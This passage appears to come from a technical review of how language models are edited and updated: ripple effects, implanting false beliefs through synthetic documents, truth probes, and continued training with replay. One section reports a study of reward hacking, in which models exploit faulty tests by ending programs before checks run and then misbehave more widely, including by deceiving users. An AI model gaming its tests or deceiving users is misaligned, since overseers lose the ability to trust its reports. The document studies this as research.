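Huang and colleagues measured unintended changes as well as propagation. Their negative ripple rate is the share of facts near the edit that should stay the same but that the model gets wrong after the edit, having gotten them right before. The rate averaged 65% across the five methods. AlphaEdit had the highest rate, 71%, although its developers designed it to protect existing knowledge.

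The formula for Δ suggests a reason. In both "Lionel Messi plays for" and "Lionel Messi is a citizen of", the key comes from the last token of the name, before the model has read the relation. The two facts have the same key, so the edit changes the matrix's output equally for both, and only later layers can distinguish them. AlphaEdit protects a sample of general knowledge, which does little to protect other facts about the edited subject.

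It is uncertain how common such damage is. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT lowered accuracy on facts that should stay the same only from 28% to 25% when the answer wasn't in the edit. But their small model got few of those facts right before the edit, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

RippleEdits covers only the facts closest to an edited fact. To study more distant facts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts that connect 100,015 entities through 39 kinds of relation. They used a language model to generate candidate facts and kept those they could confirm in Wikidata. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity.

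The updates in FACTPROP are false substitutions, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. For each one, Zhang and colleagues generated 150 questions and answers that teach the false fact, mixed in 500 others to protect unrelated knowledge, and fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance d from the update, from one link to five, counting only those the model had answered correctly beforehand:

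flip rate at distance d = facts that became wrong / facts that were right before

If the model knew 25 of the 30 facts three links away and got 9 of those 25 wrong after the update, the flip rate at that distance would be 36%. The average was also about 36% over roughly 139,000 comparisons in four recent Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Errors still occurred five links away, and the smallest model was the most resistant.

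The rates fall slowly with distance. In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, they were 94% at one link, 80% at two and 75% at five. Entities in the graph average nearly nine links, so five links can reach a large part of it, and a fact that far away has little to do with the update. General damage from fine-tuning could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues check for such damage with 50 unrelated questions, too few to detect a modest decline.

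Using false facts also makes the results harder to interpret. A real change of prime minister contradicts relatively little of what a model has learned, whereas "the capital of France is Lyon" conflicts with a lot of true text about Paris. Some flips may even be correct consequences of the edit. If Lyon were the capital, the French government would probably sit there too, but the flip rate would count that answer as an error. The results show that fine-tuning on a false fact can do widespread damage, but they may overstate the damage a true update would do.

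### Why well-connected facts suffer more

Zhang and colleagues found that, among facts the models already knew, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones in all four models, even though models learn rare facts less well. They measured a fact's popularity by the number of facts in the graph that have the same answer, so a fact whose answer is "Paris" is popular. Updates to popular facts also did more damage elsewhere, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B.

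Confusion between similar names explains few of the errors. When the names of the updated and affected entities were nearly identical, as with Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, the flip rate was 64%, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total.

The researchers then limited the damage by penalising the model during fine-tuning for changing its answers to a small set of popular questions unconnected to the update. The average flip rate for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 80% to 68%, compared with 75% when they protected random questions and 72% when they protected rare ones.

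On batches of 100 edits from other benchmarks, protecting popular facts again worked best, but the amount of damage varied widely between batches. Without any protection, Gemma-4-31B lost 77% of the facts tested after one batch and 9% after another. Protecting random facts in the second batch raised the loss from 9% to 35%, which is hard to explain except as instability between training runs. The flip rate from a single update is therefore a poor predictor of the damage from the next one.

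### Gradients, activations and the order of layers

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a signal that would show in advance which facts an edit will reach. For a fact x, the gradient ∇P(x) gives the direction in which to move the weights to make its answer more probable. They compare the gradients of two facts:

gradient similarity = cos(∇P(x), ∇P(y))

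The reasoning is easiest to see for one small training step of size ε on fact x, which changes the probability of y's answer by approximately:

ε × ∇P(x) · ∇P(y)

Teaching a model one fact also makes another fact's answer more probable if their gradients point the same way, and has almost no effect on it if the gradients are perpendicular. This effect doesn't depend on how the facts are logically related, so an edit can make a contradictory statement more probable or fail to make an obvious consequence more probable.

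Qin and colleagues tested whether an edit changes related facts by editing models to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The edited models then completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the positive and negative statements were very similar. When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to output "Syria" instead of "Arabic". In a bilingual model, edits made in one language often didn't carry over to the other, and the gradient similarity between the two languages was close to zero.

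The correlation between gradient similarity and success on dependent facts reached 0.85. But the data formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if gradient similarity predicts little within each one. The researchers found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same, and they don't claim that similar gradients cause an edit to propagate.

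*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) blames unwanted changes mainly on correlations between facts in the model's internal space, even where people see no connection. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, turn a similar idea into a simple measurement. They run the model on each fact, save the activations h at the last token of the subject, and compare them:

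entanglement = cos(h₁, h₂)

They take the activations from the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for recall. This needs no gradients and ran 2.7 times as fast as gradient similarity. To test it, they made edits with five locate-then-edit methods in three models and measured how far the outputs for other facts moved, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact for each model. The table compares the signals:

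| Signal | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (Qin and colleagues) | Success on dependent facts | Up to 0.85 |
| Gradient similarity (Baser and colleagues) | Size of change in other facts | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| Entanglement (Baser and colleagues) | Size of change in other facts | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| Similar names (Zhang and colleagues) | Right answer becoming wrong | 0.05 |

Entanglement is clearly the better predictor of how much other facts change, but the measure of change treats a fact whose answer became more probable the same as one that the edit damaged. Even after a large shift, the right answer may still be the most probable one. Baser and colleagues also chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample would.

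The high correlations are less surprising because the keys these methods edit come from the same token and nearby layers as the activations in the entanglement score. The score is therefore close to the overlap k · k′ that determines how far an edit leaks. Whether the score also predicts the damage from ordinary fine-tuning is an open question.

Huang and colleagues found that dependent facts changed correctly most often when their keys were moderately close to the edited fact's key. Propagation could get worse when the keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers. Closer keys went with more damage to facts that should have stayed the same. These are also correlations, since the researchers didn't vary the closeness themselves.

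Overlap can't explain every failure, because the order in which a model recalls facts also matters. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to edit GPT-J at different depths and asked it questions that combine two facts, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The model has to recall first that the building is the Burj Khalifa and then where it is. Earlier work suggests that models do the first step in early layers and the second in later ones.

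When He and colleagues edited layer 5, the model answered 28.3% of the two-step questions correctly if the edit concerned the first step, but only 3.9% if it concerned the second. When they edited layer 20, it answered 3.3% correctly for first-step edits and 10.0% for second-step edits. If an early layer stores the new location of the Burj Khalifa, the model's computation has already passed that layer by the time it works out which building the question means. Researchers call this "hopping too late". It can't account for all the errors, because edits in layer 20 also often failed when the question asked about the new fact directly in different words.

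Writing the same edit into six layers instead of layer 5 alone raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. But on a separate test, the share of similar facts about other subjects that stayed intact fell from 76% to 17%, and the model's text became repetitive.

He and colleagues prompted the model to answer without writing intermediate steps. A model that first writes "the tallest building is the Burj Khalifa" can start its second step from the first layer again, so hopping too late should matter less for models that reason before answering. Asking the dependent questions with and without written reasoning would show how much of a failure comes from the order of the layers. If written reasoning fixes the answer, the edited fact is available but the model fails to use it in a single pass.

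An evaluator checking for collateral change can't test every fact a model knows, and the choice of facts affects the result. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how many facts an edit damages but may miss the worst cases. Sampling facts with high entanglement or popular answers should reveal damage sooner, but the error rate will overstate the damage to the model as a whole, so the evaluator should report results from the two samples separately.

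## Whether a model reasons and acts on a fact it has been taught

Suppose someone teaches a model that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. When asked for the temperature, the model answers "450°F", or "232°C" if asked for Celsius, which takes a second step. But when a user asks it to program a smart oven, the model may still set the cake button to 350°F.

Unlike a request for oven software, a question about baking temperature, even a two-step one, resembles the sentences that taught the model the new fact. When writing the software, the model has to supply the temperature without being asked about it, and the recipes, manuals and code in its original training text all make 350°F the more likely choice.

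Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found evidence for this explanation. They trained models on 40,000 documents that treat a false claim as true and varied how diverse the documents were. Diversity made little difference to the models' answers to direct questions. But models trained on diverse documents did much better than those trained on paraphrases of a single description when tested on whether they used the claim elsewhere, a difference an evaluator would have missed by asking only direct questions.

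### Teaching a claim with synthetic documents

The oven claim is one of 24 that Slocum and colleagues taught to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In the oven world, for example, bakers also use frozen butter. The description covers some of the related facts that a one-line edit leaves unspecified.

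A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It proposes ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per claim. The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model with LoRA to predict the next token, as in its original training.

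They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document but don't train the model to predict the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, models bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. One model that had learned false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, cited them when asked how the FDA generally evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases.

Models usually began to adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most. One such claim was that most programmers skip code marked with an "ignore below" comment. After training on 40,000 different documents, 80% of answers fitted this claim, compared with 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

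### Tasks, challenges and probes

Slocum and colleagues call the degree to which a taught claim behaves like ordinary knowledge its belief depth. They measure it in three ways.

The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim without being asked about it. The tests include tasks such as writing the smart-oven software, and questions about the claim's consequences, such as safety rules for a bakery kitchen. The model also has to make rough estimates that depend on the claim. For instance, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

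Another language model judges whether each reply fits the taught claim or the original fact. The score leaves out unclear replies:

implanted belief rate = replies that fit the claim / (replies that fit the claim + replies that fit the original fact)

Leaving out unclear replies can make a large difference to the measured rate. If 12 of 40 replies fit the new belief, 450°F, while 3 fit 350°F and 25 are unclear, the rate is 80% when the unclear replies are left out and 30% when they are counted.

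The second is robustness. The researchers tell the model that it was just fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also ask it to find the errors in a passage based on the claim, and have another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The third test is whether the model's activations represent the claim as they would a true statement. A standard truth probe is trained to separate true from false statements about unrelated subjects. The claim passes only if the probe then labels a statement with 450°F true and one with 350°F false.

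The researchers also ran a stricter test with what they call an adversarial probe. They taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false and 20 true claims, and included 20 other topics in the test that it hadn't been fine-tuned on. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the taught claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic text.

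### Prompting, AlphaEdit and documents compared

The researchers compared synthetic documents with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into single-sentence edits.

Prompting and synthetic documents both led models to use most of the claims in tasks and estimates. The prompted models often abandoned the claims under pressure, while the models trained on documents mostly didn't. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, despite its fairly good score on RippleEdits. Its disadvantage was that it is designed to change single associations, such as a country's capital, and many clauses in the descriptions can't be reduced to one. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help.

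The table shows how synthetic documents performed at four levels of plausibility:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example | Under challenge | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad failed in December 2024 | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
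| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
| Obvious falsehood | 9 | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Some gave way | Detected |

The first row is the least informative. Before training, the model often favoured the false versions because the real events were surprising. It also declined to answer half of the open-ended questions about the events, compared with 20% after training, and the scores exclude these refusals. One event on the published list of false claims, the shooting of two Minnesota legislators in June 2025, really happened, so the list may include the true version of some events.

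The probability a model assigned to the false answer before training was a good predictor of how well the training would work. It explained about 60% of the variation in most of the scores.

The standard probe is weak evidence of how deeply a model believes a claim, since it also classified most prompted claims as true, and prompted models often gave those claims up when challenged. The adversarial probe's successes are also hard to interpret, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does. The probe seemed to rely partly on how "normal" a statement was, and a model can represent a claim unusually without disbelieving it.

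### Where implanted beliefs break

The clearest inconsistency appeared in a model that Slocum and colleagues taught a false law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r³, in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that contained the law, it identified the law as false.

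The model uses the new law by default but can still recall the old one when a prompt invites doubt. An evaluator who gave it only the physics problems would therefore conclude that it believed the new law, while one who asked only for the critique would conclude that it did not.

Longer reasoning didn't generally bring back the original facts. The researchers taught six claims to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods they used to extend its reasoning consistently weakened its belief in the claims. It switched between the taught claim and the original fact partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about baking cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

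Outside evidence had a much stronger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, models often abandoned the taught claim. But when the search returned the false account, the original model often adopted it, to a similar extent for most kinds of claims. A model dropping a belief after reading a document that contradicts it is therefore weak evidence that the belief was shallow.

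Models can also abandon facts they otherwise answer reliably. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes testing a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all of 30 attempts. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the prompt showed other AI agents unanimously giving the same wrong answer. A challenge test therefore needs control facts that the model learned in ordinary training. If the model abandons those just as readily as the new oven temperature, the test reveals little about how well it learned the new temperature.

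### Passing the tests without losing the old association

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) raises a more serious problem in its study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tests, for example by ending a program before the checks run. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave much more widely, including by deceiving users. Earlier work found that training with a prompt that presents the hacking as acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior.

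Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by teaching the idea beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. The trained model endorsed the idea more than the original model did on all four kinds of belief test, including adversarial ones.

Next, they trained both models on 103 coding problems with faulty tests until the models hacked the tests almost every time. Misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs of the model trained on the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 for the original. The documents had changed what the model said about reward hacking but did not prevent misalignment, and may have increased it.

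Part of the gap existed before the models learned to hack, mostly because of one test with an arguably unrealistic blackmail scenario. With that test excluded, learning to hack raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.43 in the model trained on the documents and from 0.27 to 0.30 in the original model, so the main result holds.

Synthetic documents did work when they created a new association. After training on documents that described reward hackers as tending to judge actions by their outcomes, a model that learned to hack also gave more outcome-based reasons on ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method adds associations more easily than it overrides existing ones. Replacing an outdated fact requires overriding one. However, they tested only one model, and the idea that reward hacking is acceptable is a judgement rather than a dated fact.

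In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested claims that people once accepted, such as that an ether carries light. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, had it state something its character would have believed, and then challenged that statement. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. For comparison, they trained a model to be broadly misaligned and tested it on other falsehoods, including denials of atrocities.

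The last column shows how far a truth probe's score rose, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it | Rise in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Fuller character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Broad misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The last two models behaved similarly, but the probe score rose more than twice as much in the misaligned one. The comparison is loose because the claims differed. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model takes it to be true.

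### Testing a true update

The same tests can show whether a model still relies on an outdated fact. Suppose that bakers really did switch from 350°F to 450°F in 2026 and a developer updated a model accordingly. The evaluator would write tasks that come out differently at the two temperatures and count the replies that rely on the old one. These are invented results:

| Replies relying on 350°F | Before the update | After it | After it, with the new fact in the prompt |
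|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 97% | 4% | 1% |
| Oven software | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Maintenance budget | 90% | 70% | 65% |

The oven software result shows that the update is shallow, because the model can use the new temperature when the prompt supplies it but usually doesn't otherwise. The budget result is much less useful, because even a reminder hardly changes the replies. The model may not connect baking temperature with oven wear at all.

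A true update should also be easier to teach than many of the claims in *Believe It or Not*. A new pope contradicts no basic knowledge, so the paper's results on false physics probably overstate the difficulty. The closest comparison is the paper's set of false events dated before the training cutoff, since they also conflict with training text. But most were single events with limited coverage, whereas a model may have read twelve years of text naming Francis as pope.

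Some of the tests would need rewriting. Telling the model that it was "finetuned on something false" would mislead it after a true update. The evaluator could instead give it a recipe that uses 350°F and ask what is out of date. Statements for a truth probe also need dates, since 350°F would remain the right answer for a 2015 recipe.

The probe should score the old and new statements separately, because an updated model may accept both, as in *The Future of Facts*. A single test that requires accepting the new statement and rejecting the old one would not distinguish failure to learn the new fact from failure to discard the old one.

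An evaluator could apply Jose and Stastny's lesson by teaching the updated model another fact and checking whether it builds on the old belief or the new one. For example, after fine-tuning on "the pope will visit Lisbon in spring", the model might answer "Francis" when asked who is visiting Lisbon. The old belief would then still be shaping what the model learns, even if the model answers "Leo XIV" when asked who the pope is.

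*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) applies part of this approach on a larger scale. The researchers inserted 542 facts into models using synthetic news articles, then trained the models to prefer better responses to questions about those facts. This combination outperformed the other methods they tried on questions that needed harder reasoning, including questions about the consequences of events. Adding retrieved facts to the prompt raised accuracy further, so training alone had left some needed information missing or unused.

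### Does the model believe it?

The case for calling these patterns beliefs is that the label helps predict how a model behaves when it writes code, draws up budgets and replies in debate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of attributing beliefs the intentional stance. Slocum and colleagues cite Dennett as an inspiration, and Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand in a similar way.

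A model could produce all of this by playing a character who believes the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post, argues that current tests can't distinguish this from belief. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. When asked to scrutinise its reasoning, a model told to pretend that a claim was true gave it up much more readily than a model trained on documents. The pretending model also dropped many claims when repeating them would cause real harm, while the model trained on documents was more likely to keep them.

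That makes simple pretence less likely, but a model could play a character more persistently than it does when told to pretend. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that researchers can't assume a model believes a claim just because they trained it to, and that they have to check with essentially the same tests they would use for any other belief.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) asks whether language models have editable beliefs at all, or whether some are more like databases or simulators of different agents. The answer affects what to expect from an update. A database could keep the old entry alongside the new one, and a simulator could apply the new fact as one character and the old fact as another. A rational agent would revise everything that depended on the old fact. The paper uses an ideal Bayesian agent as its standard, which updates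 by this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

A rational agent shouldn't become more confident in a claim after reading a document that openly declares it false. Slocum and colleagues tested this with models by labelling every synthetic training document as false information meant to mislead language models. The labels weakened models' belief in obviously false claims but had little effect on their belief in more plausible ones, although models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. This is strong evidence that models don't learn from text as rational agents would. Web pages marked "no longer in force" may also still teach models the old rule, though the experiment didn't test such pages.

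*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets four criteria for calling a model's internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The truth probes address only some of these criteria. They were accurate on several sets of simple statements, which supports accuracy and uniformity. But Slocum and colleagues didn't alter the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model's answers changed, so their results don't show that the model uses what the probes detect.

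The gravity model falls short on coherence, so a single verdict that it does or doesn't believe the law would mislead its users.

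## Updating a model by continued training

Generated documents can teach a model a handful of claims, but to bring a whole model up to date, a developer has to add months of news, laws and reference articles, usually without a list of the facts they change. Developers can do this with continued training, which trains the finished model further to predict the next token in recent text. It costs far less than training a new model from scratch.

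Suppose a model trained in early 2025 continues training on text from the following year. It has to add new facts, such as the results of later elections. It also has to replace outdated ones, such as the name of the pope, and keep those that are still true, such as where Pope Francis was born. These aims can conflict because all the facts share the same weights. Small changes to the weights teach the model little, but large ones can erase much of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

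### Why new text doesn't cancel old text

For each token in the new text, training reduces the loss:

loss = −log P(token | earlier tokens)

Suppose a model gives "Francis" a 90% probability of following "The pope is" and gives "Leo" 5%. Training on a sentence that continues with "Leo" raises the probability of "Leo" and tends to lower that of "Francis", because the probabilities must add up to one. Training can make old answers less likely this way, but the loss has no term for the date of a sentence or for whether an earlier statement has expired. If the next document is an old article that names Francis, training pushes the probabilities back toward "Francis".

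The loss also treats a fact that replaces an old one the same as one that adds to what was already true. "Ana Silva chairs the company" implies that the previous chair no longer holds the post, while "Ana Silva sits on the company's board" leaves the other members in place. A model can learn this difference from how people write about chairs and boards, but nothing in the training procedure makes it revise what it learned earlier. Older research on continual learning trained networks on a series of labelled tasks. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that continued training has only a stream of unlabelled text.

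Kim and colleagues, who built the EvolvingQA test from Wikipedia edits, found that passages with changed facts produced much smaller gradients than passages with new information. They suspect that an updated passage looks so much like the old one that the model barely adjusts. But the gradient covers the whole passage, so a small gradient may mainly reflect the names and numbers that stayed the same.

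### Measuring what a model forgets and gains

An early benchmark, CKL, scores the three aims separately. For *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021), Jang, Ye and colleagues took T5, a model with 737 million parameters, and trained it further on about 222,000 recent news articles. They tested it with fill-in-the-blank sentences: 17,474 about facts that can't change, 924 whose answers differ between the old and new text, and 797 whose answers appear only in the new text. They then combined the scores:

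forgetting ratio = points lost on lasting facts / (points gained on changed facts + points gained on new facts)

Suppose an update lowers a model's score on lasting facts from 60% to 54%, and raises it from 5% to 17% on changed facts and from 0% to 8% on new ones. The ratio is 6 / (12 + 8) = 0.3, and lower is better. But a model that gained 20 points on new facts and none on changed ones would also get 0.3, with every stale belief still in place. An evaluator looking for stale beliefs therefore needs the separate scores, shown here as percentages for four versions of T5:

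| Training | Lasting facts | Changed facts | New facts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | – |
| New articles only | 12.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 1.08 |
| New articles mixed with earlier text | 13.9 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.74 |
| Extra layers, with part of the model frozen | 19.6 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 0.33 |

Jang and colleagues describe the ratio as the number of facts forgotten for each one gained, but it compares percentages from sets of very different sizes. A model trained only on new articles lost about 1,970 of the lasting facts and gained about 94 of the others, yet the ratio is close to 1. The score for changed facts counts only up-to-date answers, so it doesn't show how many of the other 90% of answers were outdated.

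Repeating the same text made forgetting worse. Eight passes over a tenth of the articles left T5 with 11.9% of the lasting facts, although this took only a fifth as many training steps as four passes over all the articles. Splitting that tenth into two successive updates, with the same total number of steps, lowered that figure to 9.4%. A developer who updates a model every month should therefore test it after several updates, not just one.

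### Training only on what changed

Most of Wikipedia stays the same from month to month, so Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TemporalWiki*, tested whether a model needs to be retrained on the full text. They compared monthly copies from August to December 2021 and kept only new articles and new or changed sentences, such as one that updated a Philippine lender's branch count from 520 to 536. Each month's changes came to about 350 million tokens, compared with roughly 4.6 billion in a full copy.

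They built the test by comparing copies of Wikidata from the same months. A fact counted as unchanged if its subject, relation and object all matched an earlier entry, and as changed otherwise. They kept a changed fact only if the subject's Wikipedia article had also changed and mentioned the object. After this and further filtering, 1,776 of the first month's 1.2 million candidates remained.

Training GPT-2 Large on the first month's changes lowered its perplexity on statements of changed facts from 365 to 284, but raised it on statements of unchanged facts from 386 to 409. Training on the full copy took about ten times as long and left perplexity close to its starting values, at 360 for changed facts and 379 for unchanged ones.

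The test never compares old answers with new ones, so the fall on changed facts doesn't show that the model stopped preferring the old ones. Many of the "changed" facts were just new to Wikidata. The training text also leaves out deletions, so if an editor removes an expired sentence without replacing it, the model gets no new text about it.

### How often updated models gave the old answer

EvolvingQA measures how often a model gives the outdated answer as well as the updated one. Kim and colleagues trained T5 on all of Wikipedia as of February 2023, then on each month's changes up to August. After each update, they fine-tuned it to answer questions and counted exact matches with each answer. Across three training methods and six monthly updates, the models gave the outdated answer to 2.0 to 3.0% of the questions about changed facts and the updated answer to 2.1 to 3.0%.

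When the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers, the updated models preferred the outdated one 50 to 54% of the time, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the models remain outdated. But the original model, trained only on the February text, preferred the outdated answer just 52 to 54% of the time. It had apparently never learned most of the old facts, so the updates had few stale beliefs to replace. A better test would use only facts the model answered correctly before the update.

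The models did worst on changed numbers and dates, getting almost none right. Adding a date cue such as "As of May 2023" made the results worse, because models often repeated the cue's date when the question asked for one. A system that retrieved passages gave the updated answer 17 to 29% of the time and the outdated one 4 to 5%. It was helped by questions that closely matched the wording of the passages.

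### Half a million updates in a row

*WikiBigEdit* tests whether updates still work as they accumulate. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 questions and answers, grouped into eight successive updates. They applied these to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all now old, and tested:

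- the original questions
- rewordings of them
- versions in the voice of a character, such as a pirate
- similar facts that should stay the same
- questions that combine two of the updates

The methods that rewrite chosen weights, including ROME and MEMIT, broke down within a few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps its edits in separate copies of some weights, lasted longer, but by 10,000 edits its accuracy had returned to roughly the level before any edits. LoRA fine-tuning worked fairly well for about 100,000 updates, after which its accuracy fell to the original level or below. Averaging the newly trained weights with the earlier ones after each update, using a coefficient of 0.25, kept later results much steadier.

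Retrieval worked best. The system stored every question with its answer and added the two closest matches to the prompt. It was almost perfect on the original questions, which it only had to look up, and got 79% of the reworded ones and 66% of the character versions right. On questions that combined two updates, it did little better than the original model. It found both facts it needed only 10% of the time, because the entity that links them doesn't appear in the question, and even when it did find both, the models struggled to combine them.

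The benchmark doesn't score outdated answers separately, so it can't show how often the model gives a stale answer from its weights when the search fails to find the update. Many of its updates also don't replace an earlier fact. For example, one is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century.

### Replaying earlier text

The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes earlier training text into the new text. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), this forces the model to keep fitting the old text, so the new text can't freely overwrite what the model learned earlier. But replay also protects statements that are no longer true. If a batch contains 20 recent passages naming Leo as pope and 20 replayed ones naming Francis, a model that ignores dates will move towards giving the two names equal probability.

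T5's scores on the CKL benchmark fit this account. With replay, the model scored one point higher on lasting facts than without it, but 3.7 points lower on changed ones. However, the mix also contained a smaller share of new text, which alone could have slowed the learning of new answers. In the TemporalWiki experiments, replay lowered perplexity on unchanged facts in all four updates compared with training on changes alone. Its effect on changed facts varied, and in the last update it was the best method for both kinds. The replayed text there was at most a few months old, so relatively little of it can have become outdated.

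Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, ran a much longer test, with 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the first month and then updated them month by month. With B tokens to spend in month t, a share α goes to the new crawl and the earlier months divide the rest equally:

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α) × B / (t − 1)

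If α is one half, the 101st month gets half the tokens and each of the 100 earlier months gets 0.5%. If every month gets an equal share, the 101st gets about 1%.

The table shows how well the larger model predicted text from around its latest month. Each figure is the difference in log perplexity from a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower is better. A difference of 0.119 means perplexity is about 13% higher.

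| Text | No replay | Half replay | Equal share per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Replay, which mixes older data into the new training data, helped on mathematics and NumPy, an old and fairly stable programming library, but hurt on the faster-changing subjects. On general web text from earlier months, replaying older data for half of the training mix cut the gap from 0.082 to 0.007. This mix, combined with a learning rate that fell over the years, matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less computation.

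The PyTorch result is weaker evidence than it seems that replay restates outdated facts, because PyTorch came out in 2016 and the replayed crawls from 2013 to 2015 contain no outdated statements about it. The result could also be explained by the crawls taking up training that could have gone to text about PyTorch. Perplexity can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show which answer a model would give. An evaluator could distinguish them by replaying the same amount of old text with and without the expired statements and comparing the outdated-answer rates.

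Replay may also be less necessary for well-known facts. On Wikipedia text, models trained without replay stayed competitive even on unchanged facts. They often did best on a month's facts years after training on that month's crawl, presumably because later pages kept repeating those facts. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to training documents and filtering the replayed text, but tested neither.

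### Updating newer models

A recent crawl already contains replay, even if the developer adds none. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages crawled after the models' cutoffs. Between 60 and 70% of the addresses in these crawls had appeared in earlier crawls, though their content may have changed.

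The researchers tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after their cutoff, and five improved on events before it, which the researchers attribute mainly to the re-crawled pages. Those pages could also repeat outdated facts, but Daily Oracle doesn't test for this because it divides questions by the date of the news, not by whether a later fact replaced the answer.

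The averages hide many changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions from before its cutoff, OLMo-2-7B corrected 26.0% of its answers and got 9.3% newly wrong. Across 191 comparisons, the best-fitting line was:

share newly wrong = 0.60 × share newly right + 0.025

An update that corrects 20% of answers would thus be expected to change 14.5% from right to wrong. Some of these new errors probably come from guessing rather than forgetting. A model that answered true-or-false questions at random before and after the update would correct 25% of its answers and get another 25% newly wrong. Repeated runs without new training text would help separate guessing from forgetting.

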